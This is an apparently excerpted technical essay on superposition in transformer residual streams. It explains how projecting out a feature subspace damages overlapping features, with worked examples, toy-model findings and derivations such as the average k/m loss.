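# Superposition and the collateral damage of removing a subspace from a narrow residual stream

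## Features, the residual stream and what it means to remove a subspace

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally and how those computations produce its output. In one of its most common experiments, a researcher finds a direction in the network's internal activations that tracks some concept, deletes that direction while the network runs, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the researcher usually concludes that the network was using the concept.

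The conclusion follows only if the deletion removed the concept and little else. But a network can represent more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it means that deleting one feature's subspace generally removes part of other features too. Deleting a given number of dimensions also removes a larger share of the space in a narrower network.

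### The residual stream and its width

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each position. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. Each block computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector rather than replacing it.

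Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running total, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. After layer ℓ it is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer ℓ),

where h_0 is the embedding. A block "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Transformers also rescale the vector at each read, a step called layer normalisation, but for any one input this is close to a linear map with a single scaling factor, and most analyses fold it into the neighbouring matrices.

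Whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there until a later block cancels it. The choice of coordinate axes is arbitrary, because rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, gives the same model. Researchers therefore have no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean something, and they look for meaning in directions instead.

The stream's width, m, is its number of dimensions, which many papers write as d or d_model. These dimensions are scarce. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their outputs.

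Researchers study models of very different widths. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies two-layer transformers of width 16, 32 and 64 trained to match brackets. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses four-layer models of width 128 on similar formal tasks. Much of the work on natural language uses GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, or the Pythia models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023), which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order.

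| Model | Width m | Eight dimensions as a share of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bracket model, Sharma and colleagues | 16 | 50% |
| Largest bracket model, Sharma and colleagues | 64 | 12.5% |
| Formal-task models, Jiang | 128 | 6.3% |
| GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M | 768 | 1.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.20% |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 0.16% |

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". The linear representation hypothesis holds that the model writes each feature along a fixed direction, and that the stream is approximately the sum of these contributions. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,

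h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n,

where f_i is the value of feature i on this input, w_i is its feature direction (here a vector of length 1), and n is the number of features.

Take a stream of width 2 with two features. Let French have the direction w_1 = (1, 0) and dogs the direction w_2 = (0.6, 0.8). A French text that mentions a dog might have f_1 = 2 and f_2 = 1, which gives

h = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

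A later component can estimate the value of the French feature by taking the dot product of h with w_1. The result is 2.6, although the true value is 2. The extra 0.6 is interference from the dog feature, whose direction overlaps with w_1 (their dot product is 0.6).

A better readout here is the vector (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the dog direction. Its dot product with h is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the right answer. For dogs the corresponding vector is (0, 1.25), which gives 1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a similar pair of features to distinguish the claim that a model writes features linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them, which researchers often conflate. The direction along which a model writes a feature can differ from the one along which a probe best reads it. For a clean reading, the readout for one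 feature needs to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others. Exact readouts for all the features at once are possible only if n is no larger than m.

It is unclear how far the hypothesis holds in trained models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which linear features are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which they describe some concepts. The weak version is supported by the success of simple linear classifiers on many properties, and by the fact that adding a vector to the stream can shift behaviour predictably. But in some cases a model spreads a feature over several interacting subspaces or relies on nonlinear transformations, which is evidence against the strong version. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. The ablation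 arithmetic below only requires the weak version to hold for the features in question.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Features are in superposition when their directions overlap but their values can still be recovered, which allows n to exceed m. The French and dog features are an example, since their directions overlap and the two readouts above recover their values, even though two dimensions had room for both features at right angles. Adding a third feature in the same plane would make some overlap unavoidable.

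The idea of superposition grew out of the observation that many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. Neurons are the coordinates inside an MLP, where the model applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so the axes matter there, unlike in the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed superposition as an explanation and showed that it arises in small networks trained on synthetic data.

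A polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence of superposition, though, as Shi and colleagues show with a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, which makes it polysemantic. The dot product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so reading or deleting one feature doesn't affect the other.

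The collateral damage from ablation depends on how much feature directions overlap, whether or not individual neurons are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, because polysemantic neurons can arise without it, and the dictionary-learning methods that extract interpretable features from activations can find such features even when there is no superposition.

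### Finding a direction and projecting it out

Nobody hands the experimenter the vectors w_i. There are two usual ways to estimate one.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a property. The researcher runs the model on labelled texts, records the residual stream at some layer, fits the probe, typically a logistic regression, and uses its weight vector, scaled to length 1, as the direction. The other method, the difference of class means, subtracts the average activation over texts that lack the property from the average over texts that have it. An early, similar method subtracted the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" to get a gender direction in word embeddings.

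These methods can return different directions from the same activations. In the example above, if dogs are equally common in French and English texts, the dog contributions cancel and the difference of means points along w_1 = (1, 0). A regression probe trained to recover the French value accurately whatever the dog value is will point along (1, −0.75), or (0.8, −0.6) at length 1, which is about 37 degrees from w_1. If French texts mentioned dogs more often, the difference of means would tilt towards the dog direction. Sampling noise also changes the directions. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how language models switch between modes of response, directions fitted by difference of means on two halves of the examples had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Directions from a regularised regression had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, though they separated the test items about equally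 well.

Given a direction v of length 1, ablation removes the component of the stream along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

The dot product measures how much of h lies along v, and the subtraction takes exactly that much away, so that any component reading along v afterwards gets zero. To remove several dimensions, the researcher first picks k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace and places them as the columns of a matrix U. The projection onto the subspace is P = UUᵀ, and the ablated stream is

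h′ = (I − P)h,

where I is the identity matrix and k is the rank of the ablation. Ranks above 1 come up naturally: a linear probe for a property with K possible values has up to K − 1 independent directions.

Now remove the French direction v = (1, 0) from the example. The stream h = (2.6, 0.8) has h·v = 2.6, so

h′ = (2.6, 0.8) − 2.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

The removal eliminates the French contribution and also changes the dog contribution from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). A component that reads along the dog direction now receives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from that contribution instead of 1, a collateral loss of 36 per cent, which is the square of the overlap, 0.6. A component that used the other readout, (0, 1.25), would still receive 1. The damage therefore depends on how later layers read the stream as well as on where the features lie.

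Removing the probe's direction (0.8, −0.6) is also called "ablating the French direction", but it has a different effect. The dog contribution is unchanged because it is perpendicular to that direction, but 0.6 per unit of the French feature remains and lies exactly along the dog direction. The readout (0, 1.25) now returns 2.2 for dogs when the true value is 1.

Experimenters also choose where in the model to remove the subspace. Because the stream is a running sum, later layers can write a direction back in after a projection at a single layer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) avoids this by projecting at the input, middle and output of every layer. Experimenters can also edit the weights so that selected blocks stop writing along the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) edits the two matrices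 per layer that write to the stream, in a model of width 5,120, and notes that unedited layers can still write the same component to it.

### From a change in behaviour to a claim about meaning

Researchers usually infer that a model was using what a direction represents if removing the direction changes the model's behaviour (the positive form), and that it was not if the behaviour stays the same (the negative form). Jiang describes both inferences as a default step in probing work. *From Behavior to Mechanism* gives a recent example of the positive form. It compared an untouched model with one that had lost the fitted direction and one that had lost a random direction. The behaviour became much rarer without the fitted direction but persisted in 9 completions on one half of the data and 5 on the other, so the paper concludes that the direction carries most of the behaviour rather than all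 of it. Sharma and colleagues could read nesting depth from their bracket models, but deleting it barely reduced accuracy, so they concluded that the models were not using it.

Overlap weakens the positive form. Suppose the model's behaviour depends only on the dog feature, through a component that reads along (0.6, 0.8) and responds when the reading exceeds 0.8. On an English text about a dog, the stream is (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 1, and the component responds. Deleting the French direction lowers the reading to 0.64, so the component stops responding even though the text contains no French. An experimenter who saw only the change in behaviour would wrongly attribute it to the French feature.

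Ablating a random direction is a sensible control for the general disturbance that any deletion causes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* controls for the same disturbance by ablating a direction that failed an earlier test. Neither control shows whether an effect comes from the intended feature or a close neighbour. Shi and colleagues therefore require separate evidence that a direction represents a feature and that intervening on it changes behaviour.

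The negative form has its own weakness, because a model may hold the same information in more than one place, and removing one direction then leaves the concept available elsewhere. New probes that Jiang trained on ablated activations recovered the original accuracy in every case tested, so the ablation had not made the target unreadable.

Three questions remain. How much of the other features does a projection of rank k remove from a stream of width m? When is that loss large enough to change the model's behaviour? And after allowing for that loss, what can an experimenter infer about the meaning of the removed direction from a change in behaviour, or from the lack of one?

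## Why features share directions when they outnumber dimensions

The collateral damage from an ablation depends on how much feature directions overlap, and some overlap is unavoidable when the number of features, n, exceeds the number of dimensions, m. The minimum total overlap depends only on n and m.

### The least overlap that n directions can have

Let W be the matrix with m rows whose columns are the n unit vectors w_1, …, w_n, and let G = WᵀW. Entry (i, j) of G is the dot product w_i·w_j, so G has ones on its diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. Shi and colleagues give a short proof of the minimum using the eigenvalues of G.

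The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is n. None of them is negative, and at most m are nonzero because W has only m rows. Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries of G. When m numbers add up to n, the sum of their squares is smallest if each equals n/m, and it is then m × (n/m)² = n²/m. The diagonal accounts for n of this, so the overlaps account for at least n²/m − n:

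sum over all i ≠ j of (w_i·w_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

Equality holds exactly when WWᵀ = (n/m)I. Unit vectors that satisfy this condition form a tight frame, which means their directions cover the space evenly.

Dividing by n shows that the average feature has a total squared overlap of at least n/m − 1 with all the others. With four features per dimension this is 3, whether the width is 16 or 4,096. What changes with width is the number of features that share the total. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one, which gives the Welch bound:

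largest |w_i·w_j| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

Only equiangular tight frames reach this bound (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). These are tight frames in which every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount, though the sign can differ. As n grows, the bound rises towards 1/√m and levels off.

| Width m | Features n, at four per dimension | Smallest possible worst overlap | Limit as n grows |
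|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 256 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 768 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| 4,096 | 16,384 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

At width 4,096, a feature can overlap slightly with each of thousands of others, but at width 16 there are only 63 others, so the overlap with each has to be much larger. All of these figures are minimums, and a trained model may place features closer together than necessary, as with the French and dog directions.

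### Why a wide stream has room for many features

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In m dimensions, the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors has the same average, because one of them can serve as a coordinate axis. The dot product is therefore typically about 1/√m in size.

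Overlaps much larger than this are rare. The chance that two random unit vectors in m dimensions overlap by more than ε is at most 2exp(−mε²/2), and n vectors form fewer than n²/2 pairs. If n is below exp(mε²/4), the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than 1, so some set of n vectors has no such pair.

If overlaps can be at most 0.2, this argument guarantees room for about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions at width 4,096 and about 2,100 at width 768. It guarantees nothing useful at width 16, where the Welch bound allows at most 42 directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) gives the exponential growth in the number of nearly perpendicular directions as one reason to think superposition is plausible. It cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on packing points into fewer dimensions.

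Shi and colleagues point out that small pairwise overlaps are not enough, because a later layer has to recover feature values from a sum of many directions. Suppose 20 other features are active, each with value 1, and the overlaps have random signs. In the table's widest stream, each feature adds about 0.014 of interference, and together they typically add 0.014 × √20, or about 0.06, which is small next to a true value of 1. In the narrowest stream, they typically add about 0.98, which is about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore relies on features being sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs.

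### Two features on one axis

Shi and colleagues work through an example that shows the benefit of sharing. Two features have to fit in a single dimension, and each is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If they have opposite directions, w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1, then h = f_1 − f_2.

h is 1 when only the first feature is active and −1 when only the second is. Later layers can separate these cases with a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU(h) estimates the first feature and ReLU(−h) estimates the second. Both estimates are right unless the two features are active together, in which case h is 0, the same as when neither is active.

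Both features are active with probability p², and each estimate is then off by 1, so the total expected squared error is 2p². Giving the first feature the whole dimension and always reading the second as zero has an expected squared error of p. For features that are active on 1 per cent of inputs, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below a half, or below a third if the model uses the dropped feature's average value instead of zero.

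A linear readout does far worse than a ReLU readout. Each feature contributes half the variance of h, however rare the features are, so the best linear estimate of f_1, p + h/2, explains exactly half of f_1's variance. For rare features, this estimate is about 0.5 when f_1 is active and about −0.5 when the other feature is. The ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or 99 per cent at p = 0.01. Shi and colleagues note that a low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from the representation.

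### Three features in a plane

If three unit vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, every pair has a dot product of −1/2. The squared dot products over the six ordered pairs add up to 1.5, the minimum for n = 3 vectors in m = 2 dimensions.

Suppose the features are never negative and only one is active, with value t. The dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU turns the two negative readings into zeros, so all three estimates are exact. If two features are active with value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the ReLU leaves the right two features at half their true size. If all three are active with equal values, their vectors add up to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from an input where none is active.

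Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours, using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point of the plane as a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two of the three colours are active at once, each point corresponds to only one mixture. A single ReLU still can't recover the exact amounts, but a more elaborate readout could.

### What different readouts can recover

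The gap between linear and nonlinear readouts widens as the number of features grows. Shi and colleagues show that for n uncorrelated features of equal variance in m dimensions, the best linear readout leaves a total error of (n − m) times the variance of one feature. It therefore explains, on average, m/n of each feature's variance, which is a quarter when there are four features per dimension.

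Reading each feature along its own direction, as a probe along w_i would, is worse still. In a tight frame, the error per feature is then n/m − 1 times the feature's variance. With four features per dimension, that is three times the variance, so always guessing the feature's average would be more accurate. The best linear readout uses the same directions but divides every reading by n/m. This shrinkage is necessary because a rare feature is usually inactive, and most of the error comes from inputs on which the reading should have been zero.

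But the information isn't necessarily lost. In the example with 20 active features at width 4,096, the interference was about 0.06, while an active feature reads about 1. A threshold at 0.5 separates active from inactive features almost perfectly, although the same readings score badly on variance explained.

Assuming each feature is either present or absent, Ivanitskiy and colleagues worked out how many features can be active at once before a ReLU with a suitable negative bias stops identifying them correctly. If the active features are random and the directions form a tight frame with low overlaps, the number can be of order m/log n. Interference terms with random signs partly cancel, so the total interference grows only as the square root of the number of active features.

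The limit drops to order √m if the readout must work on every possible combination, because in some combination all the interference will push the same way. In one of their examples, 50 features share 25 dimensions with overlaps of magnitude 1/7. The ReLU identifies every combination of up to three active features. It also works on a particular combination of six, but fails on some combinations of four.

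The required width depends on the readout. Garg and colleagues proved that a single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as k² to recover every combination of k active features to within a fixed error. A readout that searches for the sparsest set of values consistent with h can succeed with a width that grows only as k log(n/k), if the directions meet certain conditions. An MLP block applies a linear map and then a simple nonlinearity, so the ReLU results are probably the closest guide to what one transformer block can recover.

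### What small trained networks do

None of this shows that training actually produces such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues tested it with a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of n feature values, each of which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list x into m dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

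h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here b is a learned bias. The loss is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by a weight I_i for that feature's importance.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of different importance, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stores the four most important features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, as in the one-axis example. At 90 per cent, it stores all five in a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

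The loss formula explains much of why features share directions. Storing another feature reduces the error on that feature but adds interference to others. When features are very sparse, most inputs that matter have only one active feature, and on those inputs a ReLU removes negative interference without increasing the loss. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it also shrinks the true values. The networks therefore favour directions at obtuse angles, which make the interference negative.

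In a pentagon, for example, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two nearest neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The total squared overlap per feature is 1.5, which is again the minimum. The ReLU zeroes the negative outputs caused by the large negative overlaps, and the networks learn a slight negative bias that cuts off the small positive ones.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features and one dimension over a range of sparsities, with the second feature from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. Each network either dropped one feature or stored both as an antipodal pair. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, which the researchers call a phase change.

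The one-axis example with yes-or-no features shows why the jump occurs. Let the second feature have importance r, no greater than 1. Dropping it gives a loss of rp, and sharing gives a loss of (1 + r)p², so sharing is better once p falls below r/(1 + r). This threshold is 1/2 for equally important features and about 0.09 when the second feature is a tenth as important. As p falls past the threshold, the best arrangement switches directly from dropping the second feature to sharing the axis. In larger toy networks, the less important features share first as sparsity increases.

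Elhage and colleagues defined a feature's dimensionality to measure how much room it gets. For unit vectors, it equals 1 / (1 + the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with the other features). A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a member of an antipodal pair scores 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that these scores add up to at most m.

In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (a twisted box with eight corners). These small shapes lay in subspaces at right angles to each other, so each feature overlapped a great deal with the few others in its own group and not at all with the rest. The two features in an antipodal pair lie on the same line, so projecting out one also removes the other.

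Such neat shapes seem unlikely to occur in language models. Elhage and colleagues call them almost too elegant to be true and suspect they are partly specific to the toy model. Making a single feature rarer is enough to collapse the pentagon into two pairs, and the model then no longer represents that feature. Training in two dimensions was also unreliable, so they trained each network several times and kept the best one. Shi and colleagues point to another toy model, with a quadratic loss, whose features form one large block instead of small shapes. The finding that sparse features come to share dimensions is more robust than the finding that they form particular shapes.

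### Related features end up close together

The features in these toy networks were mostly independent, but real features are correlated. For example, texts that mention December are more likely to mention Christmas. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained the same kind of network on correlated data in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the", and recorded which of them occurred in each chunk of text. Each word served as one feature, so they knew the true features and had realistic correlations between them.

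In these networks, interference can improve the reconstruction. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, a text that contains both produces a stronger reading for each. This extra reading does little harm because it is usually correct. When related words produce a reading for a word that is absent, the ReLU and the negative bias suppress most of the error.

The clearest case is a group of words about the Beatles that are too rare to get their own dimensions. The network hardly reconstructs "Beatles" when given that word alone. But in real texts, its reconstructions explain more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the test samples that contained it.

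The resulting geometry differs from the pentagons. Words cluster by topic, and the months form a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. The clusters were distinct in networks with 200 dimensions and weaker in those with 800. They returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

They explain both effects by the size of the weights each strategy requires. Keeping n features apart and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that add up to about n, while storing only the main patterns of co-occurrence requires a total of about m. A narrow bottleneck or a penalty on weights therefore favours the second strategy.

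A network storing 12 artificial features correlated in a ring arranged them differently depending on its width. Below six dimensions it stored them as a circle, from six to ten it used antipodal pairs, and as the width approached 12 the features became perpendicular. If this carries over to language models, models of different widths trained on the same data may differ both in which features are neighbours and in how much they overlap.

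Features that are never active at the same time can also point in largely opposite directions, because this does little harm. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occurred together. The overlaps between the groups varied more than the overlaps within them, and some were very large and negative.

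A feature's direction is likely to overlap with those of the concepts it occurs with, and possibly with those of its alternatives. Ablation can damage both, because projecting out a direction removes any component along it, whether the overlap is positive or negative. Deleting "December" should therefore damage "Christmas" more than it damages an unrelated word, and more than the average overlap would suggest. A resulting change in behaviour would look like a plausible effect of losing "December", even if it came from the damage to "Christmas".

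Prieto and colleagues also warn against treating every circle or map in activations as a sign of superposition. They trained a small network to predict whether one American city lies north-west of another, and its activations formed a map of the cities. The map came from two features that the task requires, the cities' coordinates. Keeping only the subspace of those coordinates reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing it reduced accuracy to 22 per cent.

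Prieto and colleagues study networks that are much simpler than a transformer and use the same matrix for writing and reading. They have no complete account of when a network will use correlations and when it will filter out interference.

### Interference in a trained transformer

Interference also affects the connections between features. A later feature reads from the stream along some direction, so every earlier feature with a component along that direction influences it, whether or not that is useful. Olah and colleagues call the useless or harmful connections interference weights.

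The note gives two ways to define interference weights. One compares each connection with the value it would have in an ideal network with enough dimensions, and the other is based on whether removing the connection makes the loss worse. In a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, retraining from a different random start produced similar useful connections but different interference weights. The note presents its claims as preliminary and warranting low confidence.

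Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the second definition to a real but very small language model trained at Anthropic. It has one layer, a residual stream of width 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the MLP's outputs using features that are easier to interpret.

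They then multiplied out the matrices to get the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other feature and on every possible next token. These effects are the roughly 331 million virtual weights. The model can't set them independently. For example, the direct effects of 4,096 input tokens on 4,096 output tokens form a table of 16.8 million numbers, but they all pass through 256 dimensions, so the table has a rank of at most 256.

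Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens of text to estimate each virtual weight's effectiveness, which is how much the model's predictions change without it. For samples of weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight. A weight with negligible effectiveness or negative helpfulness counts as interference.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model reads as several tokens. After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little harm because other paths through the model push the probability of "utions" back down, and because its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". The weight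 connects two tokens, so the example doesn't depend on how well the transcoder found the model's features.

Most of the virtual weights mattered very little. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when measured with natural logarithms), and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. For comparison, the model's training loss was about 3.33 nats.

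A weight's size was a poor guide to whether it could be removed. Turner and colleagues found that pruning by effectiveness hurt performance far less than pruning by size at every level they tried. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

The model still wasn't sparse after this pruning. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half were helpful on average, which would mean there are more helpful virtual weights than parameters in the original model. By another estimate, about 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, although this ignores the combined effect of removing many weights at once.

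The pruning results are weak evidence of how much of the stream an experimenter can safely remove. Turner and colleagues chose weights they had already found to have little effect, and deleting one virtual weight leaves the others unchanged. Projecting out a direction changes every virtual weight that passes through it, including the useful ones.

### How many features a large model has

Nobody knows the value of n needed to apply the overlap bound to a large language model. The toy networks can't supply it, because their designers chose n. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from these networks to real ones. A fixed list of features may also be too simple, since Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities in language models vary along curved surfaces.

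Researchers usually estimate a model's features with a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, but they largely choose how many features that network has. Olah and colleagues write that Anthropic trains cross-layer transcoders with tens of millions of features, and they worry that billions may eventually be needed. These features are spread over many layers, so each layer has fewer.

Uncertainty about the number of features matters more for the total overlap than for the largest overlap between two features. If a stream of width 5,120 held 20,000 features, the average feature would have a total squared overlap of at least 2.9 with the rest. If it held 10 million, that minimum would be about 1,950. The Welch bound on the largest overlap would be between 0.012 and 0.014 in both cases.

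Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to measure the number of features from activations. They train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and record each direction's share of the total activity. The exponential of the entropy of these shares gives an effective number of features. If F directions are equally active, this number is F.

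In toy models, where the true value is known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. No such check exists for real networks, and the result can't include features that the autoencoder missed.

Their measurements suggest that a narrow network doesn't always have superposition. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the effective number of features was no larger than the number of neurons, probably because the inputs to such tasks aren't sparse. Sharma and colleagues' bracket models also learn a formal task, so even at width 16 they may have fewer features than dimensions. If so, the minimum overlap would be zero, and any overlap between features would come from training rather than from a shortage of dimensions.

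## What a projection takes from the other features

An ablation splits every feature direction into two perpendicular parts. It deletes the part inside the removed subspace, Pw_i, and keeps the rest, (I − P)w_i. Since w_i has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖Pw_i‖² + ‖(I − P)w_i‖² = 1.

The first term is the fraction of its squared length that feature i loses. Call it q_i.

Squared length is a convenient measure because it equals the drop in a simple readout. For each unit of the feature, a readout along w_i returns 1 before the ablation and w_i·(I − P)w_i = 1 − q_i after it. For the dog feature in the earlier example, q was 0.36. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fraction to describe how a feature spreads over the eigenspaces of WWᵀ.

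### The average loss is k/m

The result below is a short derivation from these definitions, not a theorem taken from the literature. Adding up the losses of all n features gives

q_1 + … + q_n = w_1ᵀPw_1 + … + w_nᵀPw_n = tr(PWWᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first equality holds because a projection satisfies PᵀP = P, and the second because the trace of a product stays the same when its first factor moves to the end.

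In a tight frame, WWᵀ = (n/m)I, so the sum is (n/m)tr(P). The trace of a projection equals its rank, k. The features therefore lose kn/m in total, and dividing by n gives

average q_i = k/m.

This derivation uses only the subspace's rank. For a given rank, the average loss per feature is therefore the same whether the subspace comes from a careful probe, is chosen at random, or is chosen to do as much harm as possible. The choice only affects how the loss is divided among the features.

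| Width m | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 128 | 0.78% | 1.6% | 25% |
| 768 | 0.13% | 0.26% | 4.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.024% | 0.049% | 0.78% |

Ablations in narrow models can have high rank. Jiang compares ablations at a common rank of 32, which removes a quarter of the average feature in a stream of width 128. Jiang also repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction, until no probe beats chance or 100 directions are gone. A hundred directions are 78 per cent of that stream's dimensions, and Jiang notes that removing even a random subspace of that size is destructive.

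If the features don't form a tight frame, the average loss depends on which subspace is removed. It equals tr(PWWᵀ)/n, which is largest when the removed directions are the eigenvectors of WWᵀ with the largest eigenvalues. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" lie 120 degrees apart in a horizontal plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the vertical axis. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ are 1.5 for each direction in the plane and 2 for the vertical axis. Removing the vertical axis deletes both coin features and leaves the other three intact, for an average loss of 2/5, or 40 per cent. Removing a direction in the plane gives an average loss of 1.5/5, or 30 per cent. The average over the three axes is k/m, or 33 per cent.

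For a random subspace, the expected loss is k/m for any feature, however the features are arranged. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives the reason: the squared length of a unit vector along a random direction averages 1/m, and k perpendicular directions add up to k/m. A lemma in *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026), a paper in pure mathematics, gives the whole distribution. The loss follows a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (m − k)/2, so its standard deviation is

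√(2k(m − k) / (m²(m + 2))).

At rank 32 and width 128, a given feature loses 25 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Removing one random direction at width 64 takes away 1.6 per cent on average, but the standard deviation is 2.2 points, so a single draw can remove almost nothing from a particular feature or several times the average.

### Narrowness and superposition have different costs

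The k/m result depends on width and rank but not on whether features outnumber dimensions. To see what superposition adds, suppose an experimenter knows the direction of feature j exactly and removes only that direction, so P = w_jw_jᵀ. Every other feature then loses q_i = (w_i·w_j)².

If the features are orthogonal, each of these overlaps is zero, so the ablation removes the target and leaves the others unchanged, even in a stream of width 16.

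In a tight frame with n greater than m, the squared overlaps of w_j with all the features, including itself, add up to w_jᵀWWᵀw_j = n/m. The target accounts for 1, so the other features lose

n/m − 1

in total. This is the same n/m − 1 as the minimum overlap derived earlier, now in the form of damage. Divided among the n − 1 other features, it comes to (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) each, which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Removing the span of k features multiplies the total by k, as long as their directions are linearly independent.

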